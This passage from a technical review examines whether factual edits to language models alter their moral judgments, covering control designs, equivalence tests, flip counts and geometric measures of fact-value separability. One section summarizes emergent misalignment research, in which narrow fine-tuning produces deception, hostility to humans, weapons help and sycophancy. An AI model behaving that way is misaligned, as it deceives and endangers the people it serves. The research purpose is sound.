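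The number of validated hypotheses also depends on the rater. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with a small Gemini model as the rater, only 9 of the 135 trait hypotheses passed in a run with otherwise similar settings. But the different raters' results agreed that training on reasoning changed the model most and unlearning least.

Training on reasoning reduced the model's agreement with statements against LGBTQ rights by 0.32 on the yes-or-no test, so the test is sensitive enough to detect a large change. The near-zero result after the ten edits is therefore some evidence that the model's agreement with value statements stayed the same.

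Free-form answers can also differ without a change in values. After training on reasoning, the model's agreement with narcissistic statements changed by 0.04, but the AUC for its free-form answers was 0.90 because the model now analyzed each statement step by step. The free-form test can also miss a change in agreement. The unlearned model's agreement with utilitarian statements fell by 0.09, yet no hypothesis about that trait passed.

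The ten edits clearly changed how the model wrote, but it is much less certain that they changed its values. Pope and colleagues did not run the control edits that could help separate the two effects.

### How much moral verdicts depend on wording

If a small change in wording alters a model's answer as much as an edit does, a tester could easily mistake one effect for the other. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how changes in wording affect moral judgments. It used 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in which the narrator asks whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

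The researchers then changed how the model read the story or how it had to answer, while keeping the conflict the same. The table shows how often verdicts changed:

| Change | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same question three times) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
| Minor details added, removed or altered | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
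| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| Free-form advice with no set verdicts | 55.0% | 47–69% |

Minor changes in wording made no more difference than asking the same question again, but the format of the answer made a large difference. The models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to choose from set verdicts, but in only 9% when they could respond freely. In their free responses, they mostly offered support and practical advice. This makes the gap between Pope and colleagues' two tests less surprising, since even unedited models can seem to hold different moral views in different formats.

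Free-form answers are also harder to score. Two people who sorted them into the five verdicts agreed 66% of the time, compared with 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator. A tester using free-form moral answers should therefore probably have scorers answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it approves of the lie.

Dilemmas can still be used to test edits despite their sensitivity to wording. A tester can ask the model exactly the same questions before and after an edit, so wording alone can't explain a difference. However, a shift that appears with only one wording may come from how the edited model processes that phrase. Averages over many dilemmas are steadier than single verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the changes caused by minor details went in both directions and largely canceled out.

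*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similarly stable average. It used dilemmas in which a model chooses whether to first help a living being or deal with an object. Across 262 paraphrased prompts and four models, the rate of choosing the living being showed no statistically reliable change. However, the paraphrases were strict and kept even the order of the options.

The choice of dilemmas also affects how well a test can detect a change in values. Changes to the story overturned 54% of the verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other party. Clear cases give steadier scores, but a small shift in the model's values is less likely to change its verdict on them. Ambiguous cases are more sensitive to both real shifts and random variation, so a tester needs more of them.

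### Questionnaires and open text

Questionnaires about stated values are easier to score because the model has to choose from a fixed list. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses versions of Schwartz's portrait survey, in which the model answers each item with one of six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The options are presented in both orders, which helps to show whether the model simply tends to choose the ones at the top.

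Small differences in wording can change the answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested models on 6 to 20 versions of each question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. Answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalised or whether "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. Models also preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", which means nearly the same thing. On ten-point scales, their answers were so erratic that the project reduced those questions to two options. This is a serious drawback for detecting an edit's effects, because a two-option question can hide a moderate change in how much the model values something.

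The way the tester obtains answers also affects the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the same survey in three languages and found that results differed significantly depending on whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first, and on whether it gave its most likely answer or one sampled at random from its likely answers. A before-and-after comparison should therefore keep all these settings fixed.

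Averaging over many versions of a question reduces this noise, but *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that more prompts can't show whether the answers reflect an underlying belief. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) instead infers values from what models write at different lengths and in different applications, and warns that results from existing value tests may not carry over to other uses. An edited model could answer a questionnaire exactly as before and still give different advice.

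Much less is known about how stable sentiment scores for open text are. BOLD contains 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. The model completes each opening, such as "Many even attribute Christianity for being". A tester can then rate the completions and compare the averages for different groups.

Pope and colleagues used BOLD to look for differences of any kind. They did not score the completions for sentiment or check whether their results held with reworded openings. Their results do show a problem with automatic sentiment scores. A scorer would probably rate a text about an imprisoned dissident as more negative than one about a successful actor, even if both texts were equally sympathetic to their subjects. Edits that make a model write about political prisoners could therefore lower its average sentiment score without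 making it more hostile toward anyone.

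## How to tell a change in values from general damage

Suppose a model edited to treat xanthan gum as poisonous is asked about a dressing that contains it, and answers yes to "Is it wrong to serve guests this dressing?" The model may have inferred this from the new fact, which would be a warranted shift. The edit may instead have made the model harsher about everything, which would be unwarranted, or damaged it so badly that it answers yes to most questions. Asking "Is it fine to serve guests this dressing?" would expose a model that always says yes, but other kinds of damage are harder to recognize. To rule them out, a tester has to compare the edit with other changes to the same model.

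### Four interventions

Researchers have used the parts of the following design separately, but apparently not together to study values, so it is a proposal and not an established test. The tester starts from the same unedited model each time, makes one of four changes, and asks the same moral questions before and after:

- **A neutral edit** makes Sydney the capital of Australia.
- **A value-relevant edit** makes the model believe that an ordinary serving of xanthan gum causes serious harm.
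- **A rewrite of a known fact** runs the editing method on "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which the model already accepts.
- **A random weight change** adds random numbers to the same layers, scaled to the size of a real edit.

Rewriting a fact that the model already states correctly shows what the editing procedure does when no belief changes. The closest precedent is probably *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), which separated edits whose statement was already true from the rest. A method like ROME has little to change in this case, so the tester may have to scale the rewrite up to the size of the neutral edit to make the comparison fair.

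The three views predict different patterns:

| Intervention | Edits are precise | Editing wears values down | Values depend on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit | No shift | Shifts on many moral questions as edits add up | No shift |
| Value-relevant edit | Shifts only on questions that name xanthan gum | About the same as neutral edits | Shifts wherever the fact matters, even if the question only describes the gum |
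| Rewrite | No shift | About the same as neutral edits | No shift |
| Random change | No shift | Shifts if it does as much damage as the edits | No shift |

General damage builds up over many edits, so the tester should also run the test with several hundred edits of each kind. The precision and belief views differ mainly on questions that describe xanthan gum without naming it.

Suppose the neutral edit changes the verdict on lying to a friend, but the rewrite and the random change do not. None of the three views predicts this result, which would suggest that the new content caused an unwarranted shift. Pope and colleagues had no such comparison for their ten edits.

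The edit about Australia is a poor control for questions about the dressing, because edits do most of their damage to other facts about the same subject. A neutral edit about xanthan gum, such as changing the country where chemists first made it, would be a better control. If that edit also makes the model object to the dressing, the objection probably doesn't come from a belief about poison.

### Why equal size is not equal damage

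Anand (2026) used several of these controls in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, which did not study values. The experiment gave Qwen2.5 7B documents that agreed or conflicted with its stored knowledge, and measured which it relied on. All the test questions were about unedited facts. Anand ranked the model's choices from most to least confident, then averaged the error rate over increasingly large shares of them, starting with the most confident.

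After 1,000 edits with a gentle version of LoRA, this average error had risen by 0.107, although the model's score on the MMLU exam had not changed. Random changes of equal size raised the error by only 0.005. The edits had therefore made the model worse at judging evidence, and neither the exam nor the comparison with random changes indicated that general damage was the cause.

But random noise of equal size did almost nothing to the model, so nearly any real effect of editing would look large in comparison. Anand therefore also increased the noise in five steps. At the highest level, the MMLU score fell from 62.75% to 37.25%, and the average error rose by 0.088. MEMIT edits raised the average error by 0.102, while the MMLU score was still 60.5%. This is much stronger evidence that editing does a specific kind of harm, because the noise did far more general damage but raised the average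 error less.

MEMIT made the model more inclined to believe documents that contradicted its memory, with a median shift of 1.69 on a log-odds scale. Noise that did slightly more general damage produced a median shift of 1.25, so damage alone could account for most of the average shift in trust, though not for the loss of judgment about individual documents. Damage could also explain why moral answers became harsher on average after editing, if they did. A tester therefore needs to compare the edit with two random changes, one that matches it in size and another that matches it in damage.

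As a control, Anand also gave each edit the answer to a different fact. With an aggressive LoRA setting, 100 of these scrambled edits reproduced the whole effect of the real ones on one measure, so Anand treated that effect as a product of the training procedure. The control stopped being useful at 1,000 edits because the scrambled edits wrecked the model.

### Checking that the belief took hold

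After the value-relevant edit, and before looking at any moral answers, the tester should measure belief depth by checking whether the model uses the new fact when questions are reworded and in practical tasks. One question could ask what to do for a guest who has just eaten the dressing. Each question should go in a fresh conversation. Otherwise, the model's own statement that the gum is harmful becomes part of the next prompt, and the test measures the effect of that statement as well as the edit.

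Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits. This makes sense for studying inference, but it could bias a comparison with random changes if the successful edits also tend to be the largest. The tester can avoid this by matching each random change in size to a particular successful edit, and by reporting results for all edits as well as for the successful ones.

A positive control also helps show that the moral questions can detect a real shift. Ripa and Davies edited moral judgments directly, and a similar edit could serve as the control. If the tester changes the model's judgment of lying and the score on questions about lying doesn't change, then an unchanged score after the capital-city edit is no evidence that the model's values stayed the same.

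### Why "no significant change" does not mean "unchanged"

Suppose a tester asks 500 yes-or-no moral questions before and after a neutral edit. Thirty answers change from "acceptable" to "wrong", and 20 change the other way. The net change is 10 answers out of 500, or 2 percentage points toward "wrong".

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time, so the change is not statistically significant by the usual test. This only means that the data don't rule out a net change of zero. A test with five questions would almost never give a significant result, whatever the edit did.

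To support the claim that values stayed the same, the tester needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends this test when developers shrink a model and claim that it performs as well as before. The tester declares a margin in advance, which is the largest net change that would be too small to matter. The claim passes if the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely inside that margin.

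Take a margin of 3 points. With *b* answers changing one way and *c* the other, out of *n* questions, the net change *d* and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.02, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.0004}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

The 90% interval is d ± 1.645 × SE, which runs from about 0.3 points toward "acceptable" to 4.3 points toward "wrong". Since 4.3 is more than the 3-point margin, the edit fails the equivalence test. The data show neither that the model's average verdict moved nor that it stayed within the margin.

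The share of answers that change largely determines how many questions the test needs. If 10% of answers change but the true net effect is zero, a test with 500 questions and a margin of 3 points passes only about 37% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% takes roughly 950 questions.

A change can also be statistically significant and still within the margin. With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, for example, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.7 points. In *NOLLI* (2026), four models had significantly different scores on the English and Korean versions of its puzzles, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

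The choice of margin is a judgment, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support, which is about 4.3 points in the example. Readers can then decide whether a shift of that size would matter.

This equivalence test applies only to answers that should stay the same. After the value-relevant edit, the tester should score questions about the dressing separately, by whether the answers changed in the way the new fact warrants.

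### Counting flips

Even passing an equivalence test wouldn't show that individual answers stayed the same. In the example, 50 of the 500 answers (10%) changed, but most of the changes canceled out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting these "flips" in both directions when comparing a compressed model with the original. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

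Some answers would have flipped without any edit, so the tester should also run the unedited model twice and count the flips between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips above such a baseline.

Whether a given number of changed answers suggests that an edit had an effect depends on how often the model changes its answers without one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked models the same moral questions again after three days to four weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 97.5%, and a model called Luna 85.6%. At those rates, repeating 500 questions would produce about 6 changed answers with Sonnet, 12 or 13 with Haiku, and 72 with Luna. Fifty changed answers after an edit would therefore be far above the baseline for either Claude model but below it for Luna.

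Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, reduces variation between reruns. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that reruns are still needed, partly because of small rounding differences in the computation. Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the rerun baseline less informative. A model that is almost evenly split between yes and no may give the same answer on every rerun, then flip after a tiny change to its weights. The random weight change is a better baseline in that case.

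Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found unstable questions by running each moral dilemma repeatedly. They used runs 2 to 15 to measure how much the verdicts varied and kept run 1 as the baseline for counting flips. Using separate runs prevents one unusual answer from making a question look both unstable and changed. A tester could do the same with the unedited model, then check whether an edit changes answers only on the unstable questions or also on those the model had always answered the same way. Changes on the consistently answered questions would be much better evidence of a real shift.

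The tester should vary the wording too, especially with the small open models that researchers usually edit. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reworded questionnaire prompts without changing their meaning. The share of consistent answers was as low as 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B on a racism scale and 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a sexism scale.

If another model scores free-form answers, variation in its scoring also affects the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on which answer was better when they were shown the same pair again. The tester should therefore rerun the judge as well as the model being tested.

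All these calculations treat the edit as fixed. Five hundred questions can give a precise estimate of one edit's effect, but that estimate is little help in predicting the effect of the next edit. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to a Mistral model in three different orders, and the increase in average error ranged from 0.047 to 0.149. To support a claim about editing in general, a study needs to test many edits in several orders and report an interval that reflects the variation across edits and orders.

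### Looking for damage at several distances

General ability tests can miss damage close to the edit. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) show how to look for it with layers of checks. Their method stops a model from reciting memorized text, such as the rest of the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, by changing what a few neurons add to its internal state. The method doesn't edit facts or values, but the same checks would work for edits to either.

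The narrowest check tests the edited model on other passages where the next word is one that the edit suppressed. The researchers included only passages where the unedited model predicted that word correctly, and counted how many the edited model got wrong. A broader check compares the model's predictions on random passages before and after the edit. The broadest check measures how well the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text and how it scores on three question-answering and reasoning tasks.

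In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, the main version of the method broke 19.3% of the predictions in the closest check, but scores on the three tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. So if a model's moral answer changes after a factual edit, an unchanged exam score is weak evidence that the cause was a change in values rather than damage.

Editing random neurons in the same way broke only 0.06% of the predictions, so the damage came from changing those particular neurons. However, Hakimi and colleagues matched the number of changes but not their size, so this is a weaker control than Anand's.

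After the food-additive edit, the closest check on values could use moral questions about food and hospitality whose answers don't depend on xanthan gum, such as whether it is wrong to arrive late for dinner. The next check would use unrelated moral questions, including the one about lying to a friend. The broadest check could stay the same. A shift on the dinner question alone would point to an effect limited to nearby topics, while shifts on all three checks would suggest general damage.

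The tester should repeat these checks throughout a series of edits, because damage can appear suddenly. Hakimi and colleagues made 100 edits to OLMo in three different orders. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, it had risen by an average of 52.9, but by only 1.5 in one order and by 107.7 in another.

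### What one overall score hides

An overall moral score can also hide which values changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Emergent misalignment here comes from fine-tuning on bad examples, not factual editing, but studying it also requires separating a change in behavior from a loss of ability.

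They trained eight open models on 13 datasets each, which gave 104 altered models. They then measured eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behavior, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible:

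$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A behavior that rises from 20% to 60% of answers therefore has a shift of 0.5.

Earlier research usually reported only the share of answers to eight open-ended questions that a judge considered misaligned. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical scores on this measure. In the typical pair, the two models' shifts differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they were furthest apart, four times what sampling noise would produce. Training on insecure code gave an average overall score of 0.00, even though the shift in discrimination was 0.18.

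Still, the behaviors mostly moved together. A single shared pattern explained 77.5% of the variation in the shifts, the next pattern (mainly deception) 9.8%, and the third (mainly weapons) 4.1%. The researchers summarized this as an effective number of dimensions, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$\frac{1}{0.775^2 + 0.098^2 + 0.041^2 + \dots} \approx 1.63$$

The result would be 1 if all eight behaviors were perfectly correlated, and 8 if they varied independently and equally. The actual figure, 1.63, is close to 1, so a single score is a reasonable measure of how much a model changed but a poor guide to what changed. The figure probably understates the differences that matter for edits, because the researchers first subtracted each dataset's average pattern. That removed the differences due to what the models had learned, which are the ones the belief view is about.

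A broad change in behavior can come from the content of the training, with little loss of ability, so a shift in every value at once is not reliable evidence of damage. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.23 in the misaligned models and −0.02 in the controls, while average ability differed by 1.5 percentage points. If many values shift after a factual edit, the tester still needs to compare the result with the neutral edit and the damage-matched random change to find out why.

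## Ways to measure whether a fact and a value are separable

Comparing a model before and after an edit can show whether its values shifted, but a developer with thousands of facts to correct would rather know in advance which corrections are likely to affect moral answers. Several measures could help predict this, all of which require access to the model's weights or activations. Some compare concepts, some compare facts, and one compares the inputs to a single layer, so a fact and a value can look separable on one measure and entangled on another.

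### The cosine between two directions

The simplest measure compares two directions in activation space, such as one for approval of an act and one for a belief about xanthan gum. For directions a and b, the cosine is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{T}b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where aᵀb is the sum of the products of matching components and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If they are at right angles, moving the model's internal state along a doesn't change its position along b. That is the reason for treating a cosine of zero as a sign of separability.

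A tester first needs a direction for each concept. The usual choice is the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation at one layer for texts that express the concept (say, approval) and μ₀ is the average for texts that express its opposite. For a single fact, one set of texts could treat xanthan gum as poisonous and the other as harmless. But texts about poison also tend to be grimmer, so the difference would partly be a sentiment direction. Its cosine similarity with a real sentiment direction could be high even if the model stores the fact separately, so the tester should match the tone of the two sets.

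A cosine near zero can also occur by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a badly estimated direction will usually have a low cosine with any other direction. Before relying on a low cosine, the tester should check that each direction works for its own concept.

### Reading a concept and controlling it

Instead of taking the mean difference, a tester can look for the direction that best detects the concept, known as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, connect the two with one formula:

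$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the covariance affects w_λ. When λ is very large, w_λ is the mean difference. If Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ approaches the direction that best separates the two kinds of text as λ approaches zero.

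The best probe for a concept may be a poor way to control it. Suppose an internal state has two components. The first rises when a text is approving but also varies with the text's length, and the second varies only with length. The best probe for approval subtracts the second component from the first to cancel out length, so its direction is (1, −1). But approval changes only the first component, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Adding the probe direction to the state would also change the second component, as if the text's length had changed.

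The choice also affects the cosine. A fact with the direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the mean difference and −0.71 with the probe. In real models, the two methods sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between the two estimates was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen and at least 0.94 in the other cases.

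*Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a probe can also detect a variable in a model's activations that has no causal effect on its output. Billa (2026) gives a more specific explanation in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. A model's last step converts its internal state into a score for every possible next word, and adding a direction to that state changes the scores by roughly the scores the direction would produce on its own. If the direction doesn't raise the scores of the relevant words, adding it won't have the intended effect, even if a probe detects the concept easily.

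To predict whether changing a fact will change a value, we need both the direction in which the fact moves the model's state and the direction from which later layers read the value. A cosine between two directions of the same kind leaves out one of these. The cosine is also the same in either order, so it can't represent a one-way influence like the one Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal.

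Value directions may also need updating after many edits. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The difference between reasoning tasks and factual questions was perfectly readable in both, but the two models' mean-difference directions had an average cosine of only 0.45. A single factual edit changes a model far less than this training did, so the problem probably arises only after many edits.

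### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that the ordinary cosine is arbitrary. They look at the model's last step, which has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between word vectors. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for example, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes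 more broadly that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues choose the angles by starting from concepts that can vary freely of each other, which they call "causally separable". Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both changes. A causal inner product is one under which all causally separable concepts are at right angles. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept tells you little about its value on another. This leads to

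$$\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b, \qquad \cos_C(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle_C}{\sqrt{\langle a,a\rangle_C\,\langle b,b\rangle_C}}$$

Here a and b are each an average of differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. Other inner products would also meet the requirement, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them.

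An advantage of this approach is that it connects reading with control. The vector Cov(γ)⁻¹a is the one to add to λ(x) to change concept a, and if ⟨a, b⟩_C is zero, adding it leaves concept b alone. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha\,\bar\ell_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell)$$

where ℓ is the rescaled text vector, ℓ̄_m is the direction for attribute m, α is the strength of the push and z is another attribute. Pushing the state along m does not change the probability of z.

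The measure uses only the model's word vectors and a list of word pairs for each concept, so it takes little compute. Pairs such as "kind" and "cruel" could represent a value. A fact is harder to represent this way, because "Sydney" minus "Canberra" represents the difference between two cities, not a belief about which is the capital. Park and colleagues also don't address the middle layers, which ROME edits.

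Two beliefs can also be causally separable but depend on each other in a model's reasoning. For example, someone could write that xanthan gum is poisonous and that serving it is fine, so the two claims can vary freely in text. But a model that believed xanthan gum was poisonous should stop saying that serving it is fine.

The case that an edit will leave values alone depends on results near zero, which are weak evidence even within this framework. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to pairs of languages. They warned that near-right angles can come simply from rescaling a high-dimensional space, so they paid more attention to the pairs that were not at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that right angles appear practically everywhere with this kind of method, even where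 they shouldn't.

### GradSim and CLaRE

Two other measures compare a pair of facts directly, without a direction for either. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced GradSim:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here q_x is a question about the first fact and a_x is the model's original answer, while q_y and a_y are the question and original answer for the second fact. The model's weights are θ, and P_θ is the probability of the answer given the question. The gradient, ∇_θ, measures how quickly that probability changes as each weight changes. Qin and colleagues reason that facts stored in similar weights will respond similarly when an edit changes those weights.

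A very small fine-tuning step along one fact's gradient changes the probability of the other answer almost exactly in proportion to GradSim times the lengths of the two gradients. GradSim is a cosine and leaves out those lengths, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It is less closely related to the effect of a ROME edit, because ROME changes only one matrix and doesn't follow the gradient.

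To apply GradSim to a value, a tester could use "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" as the second question and "yes" as its answer. A positive score would suggest that an edit making "Canberra" less likely also makes "yes" less likely. A score near zero would suggest that the edit has little effect on "yes".

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed CLaRE as a cheaper alternative:

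$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(h_i^{L},\, h_j^{L})$$

where h_i^L is the model's hidden state for fact i at layer L, at the last token of the subject. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the top and bottom of the fraction.) L is the last of the layers thought to store facts, such as layer 9 in Llama 3 8B. Baser and colleagues chose it because later layers can combine the fact with other information. CLaRE requires running the model only as far as that layer. The state takes up about 16 kilobytes in Llama 3 8B, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. They treat scores above 0.7 as a sign that two facts are highly entangled.

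A moral question has no obvious subject, so the tester has to choose which token to use. Ripa and Davies used the last token of the action phrase for their keys. CLaRE also compares whole states, so anything that most states have in common raises the score for every pair.

GradSim uses the original answer and CLaRE uses only the prompt, so neither score depends on the new answer. An edit that makes xanthan gum deadly therefore gets the same score against a moral question as an edit that makes it nutritious, although only the first gives a reason to object to a dressing that contains it.

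### Key overlap and a case where the measures disagree

Key overlap, the share of a ROME edit's effect that reaches another input at the edited layer, is the fraction in the formula for ROME's update:

$$p(k_*,k) = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here k\* is the edited subject's key, k is the other input's key and C is the covariance of the layer's keys. Once the tester has C, getting a key only requires running the model up to that layer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same fraction and interpret it as a comparison in "whitened" space, where the keys are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The causal inner product makes a similar adjustment, but uses the covariance of the word vectors rather than of the keys.

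A two-component example shows how far key overlap can differ from the plain cosine. Suppose the first component of the keys has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, so that C = diag(4, 1), and let k\* = (2, 1). The denominator is then 2²/4 + 1² = 2. For k = (2, −1), the numerator is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the overlap is 0, while the cosine is 0.6. For k = (−1, 2), the numerator is −2/4 + 2 = 1.5, so the overlap is 0.75, while the cosine is 0.

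| Other key k | Plain cosine with k\* | Key overlap |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.75 |

A ROME edit leaves the layer's output for the first input unchanged, while the second input receives three quarters of the edit's effect. Based on the cosine, we would instead expect the edit to affect the first input and not the second.

The right comparison depends on the editing method. If a developer instead fine-tuned the same matrix with one gradient step at the subject's token, the effect on another input would be proportional to the plain product k\*ᵀk. The edit would then affect the input (2, −1) but not (−1, 2). A measure that works for ROME may therefore fail for fine-tuning, even in the same layer of the same model.

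Key overlap also depends on which fact someone edits. Editing the subject with key (−1, 2) instead would give an overlap with (2, 1) of 1.5/4.25, or about 0.35, rather than 0.75. Unlike a cosine, key overlap can exceed 1, because a longer key receives more of the edit.

### What the edit adds to the output

Key overlap measures how much of an edit reaches an input, not what the edit does there. Its value, like those of GradSim and CLaRE, would be the same whether the edit described xanthan gum as deadly or nutritious. It leaves out r, the change the edit makes to the layer's output for the edited subject.

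Let u be a value direction of length one at the edited layer. The edit changes the output for another input by p(k\*, k) times r, so the movement along u is

$$u^{T}\Delta k = p(k_*,k)\,\cdot\,u^{T}r$$

where Δ is the change to the weight matrix and uᵀr is the projection of r on u. Take the input with an overlap of 0.75 and let u = (0, 1). If r = (3, 1), the projection is 1 and the state moves 0.75 along the value direction. If r = (3, 0), the projection is 0 and the state doesn't move along u at all, even though three quarters of a large edit reaches it. At this layer, an edit spares a value if either factor is zero.

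For the question about lying to a friend, the first factor should be small, since a typical overlap in GPT-2 XL is about one eightieth. For a question that names xanthan gum, the overlap is close to 1 at the name, so the result depends mainly on the second factor. For a series of edits, Hu and colleagues' formula adds up the contributions, each with its own overlap and r, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel out.

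GradSim has a similar structure. For a single matrix and a single token, it equals the cosine between the two keys times the cosine between the output changes that would most increase the probability of each answer. It is also zero if either cosine is zero, but the second cosine depends on the original answer rather than on what the edit writes.

The two-factor formula holds only at the edited layer. Attention can carry the change to other tokens, and later layers can turn movement at right angles to u into movement along a value direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one of two directions at right angles can still affect the other. Some of this mixing is desirable, because a warranted change in the verdict on the dressing may depend on it. A zero at the edited layer therefore doesn't rule out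 a shift, warranted or not.

### Steering one concept and measuring the other

The most direct test is to change one concept inside the model and see whether answers about the other change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does the first part with directions for moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern such as care and fairness. It replaces the internal state h with

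$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push and whether it is toward or away from the concept. To test separability, a tester would steer along a fact's direction and measure the average change in a value-laden answer:

$$S_{\text{fact}\to\text{value}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big[P_T(\text{wrong}\mid q) - P_0(\text{wrong}\mid q)\big]$$

Q is a set of moral questions, and P₀ and P_T are the model's probabilities without steering and with steering along the fact. Steering along the value and measuring answers about the fact gives a second number, which may be quite different. Unlike a cosine, this test can therefore show influence that runs only one way. It also includes the effects of later layers.

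A strong enough push will change almost any answer, so the tester also has to limit the side effects. Sadeghi and Becker do this with a set N of neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

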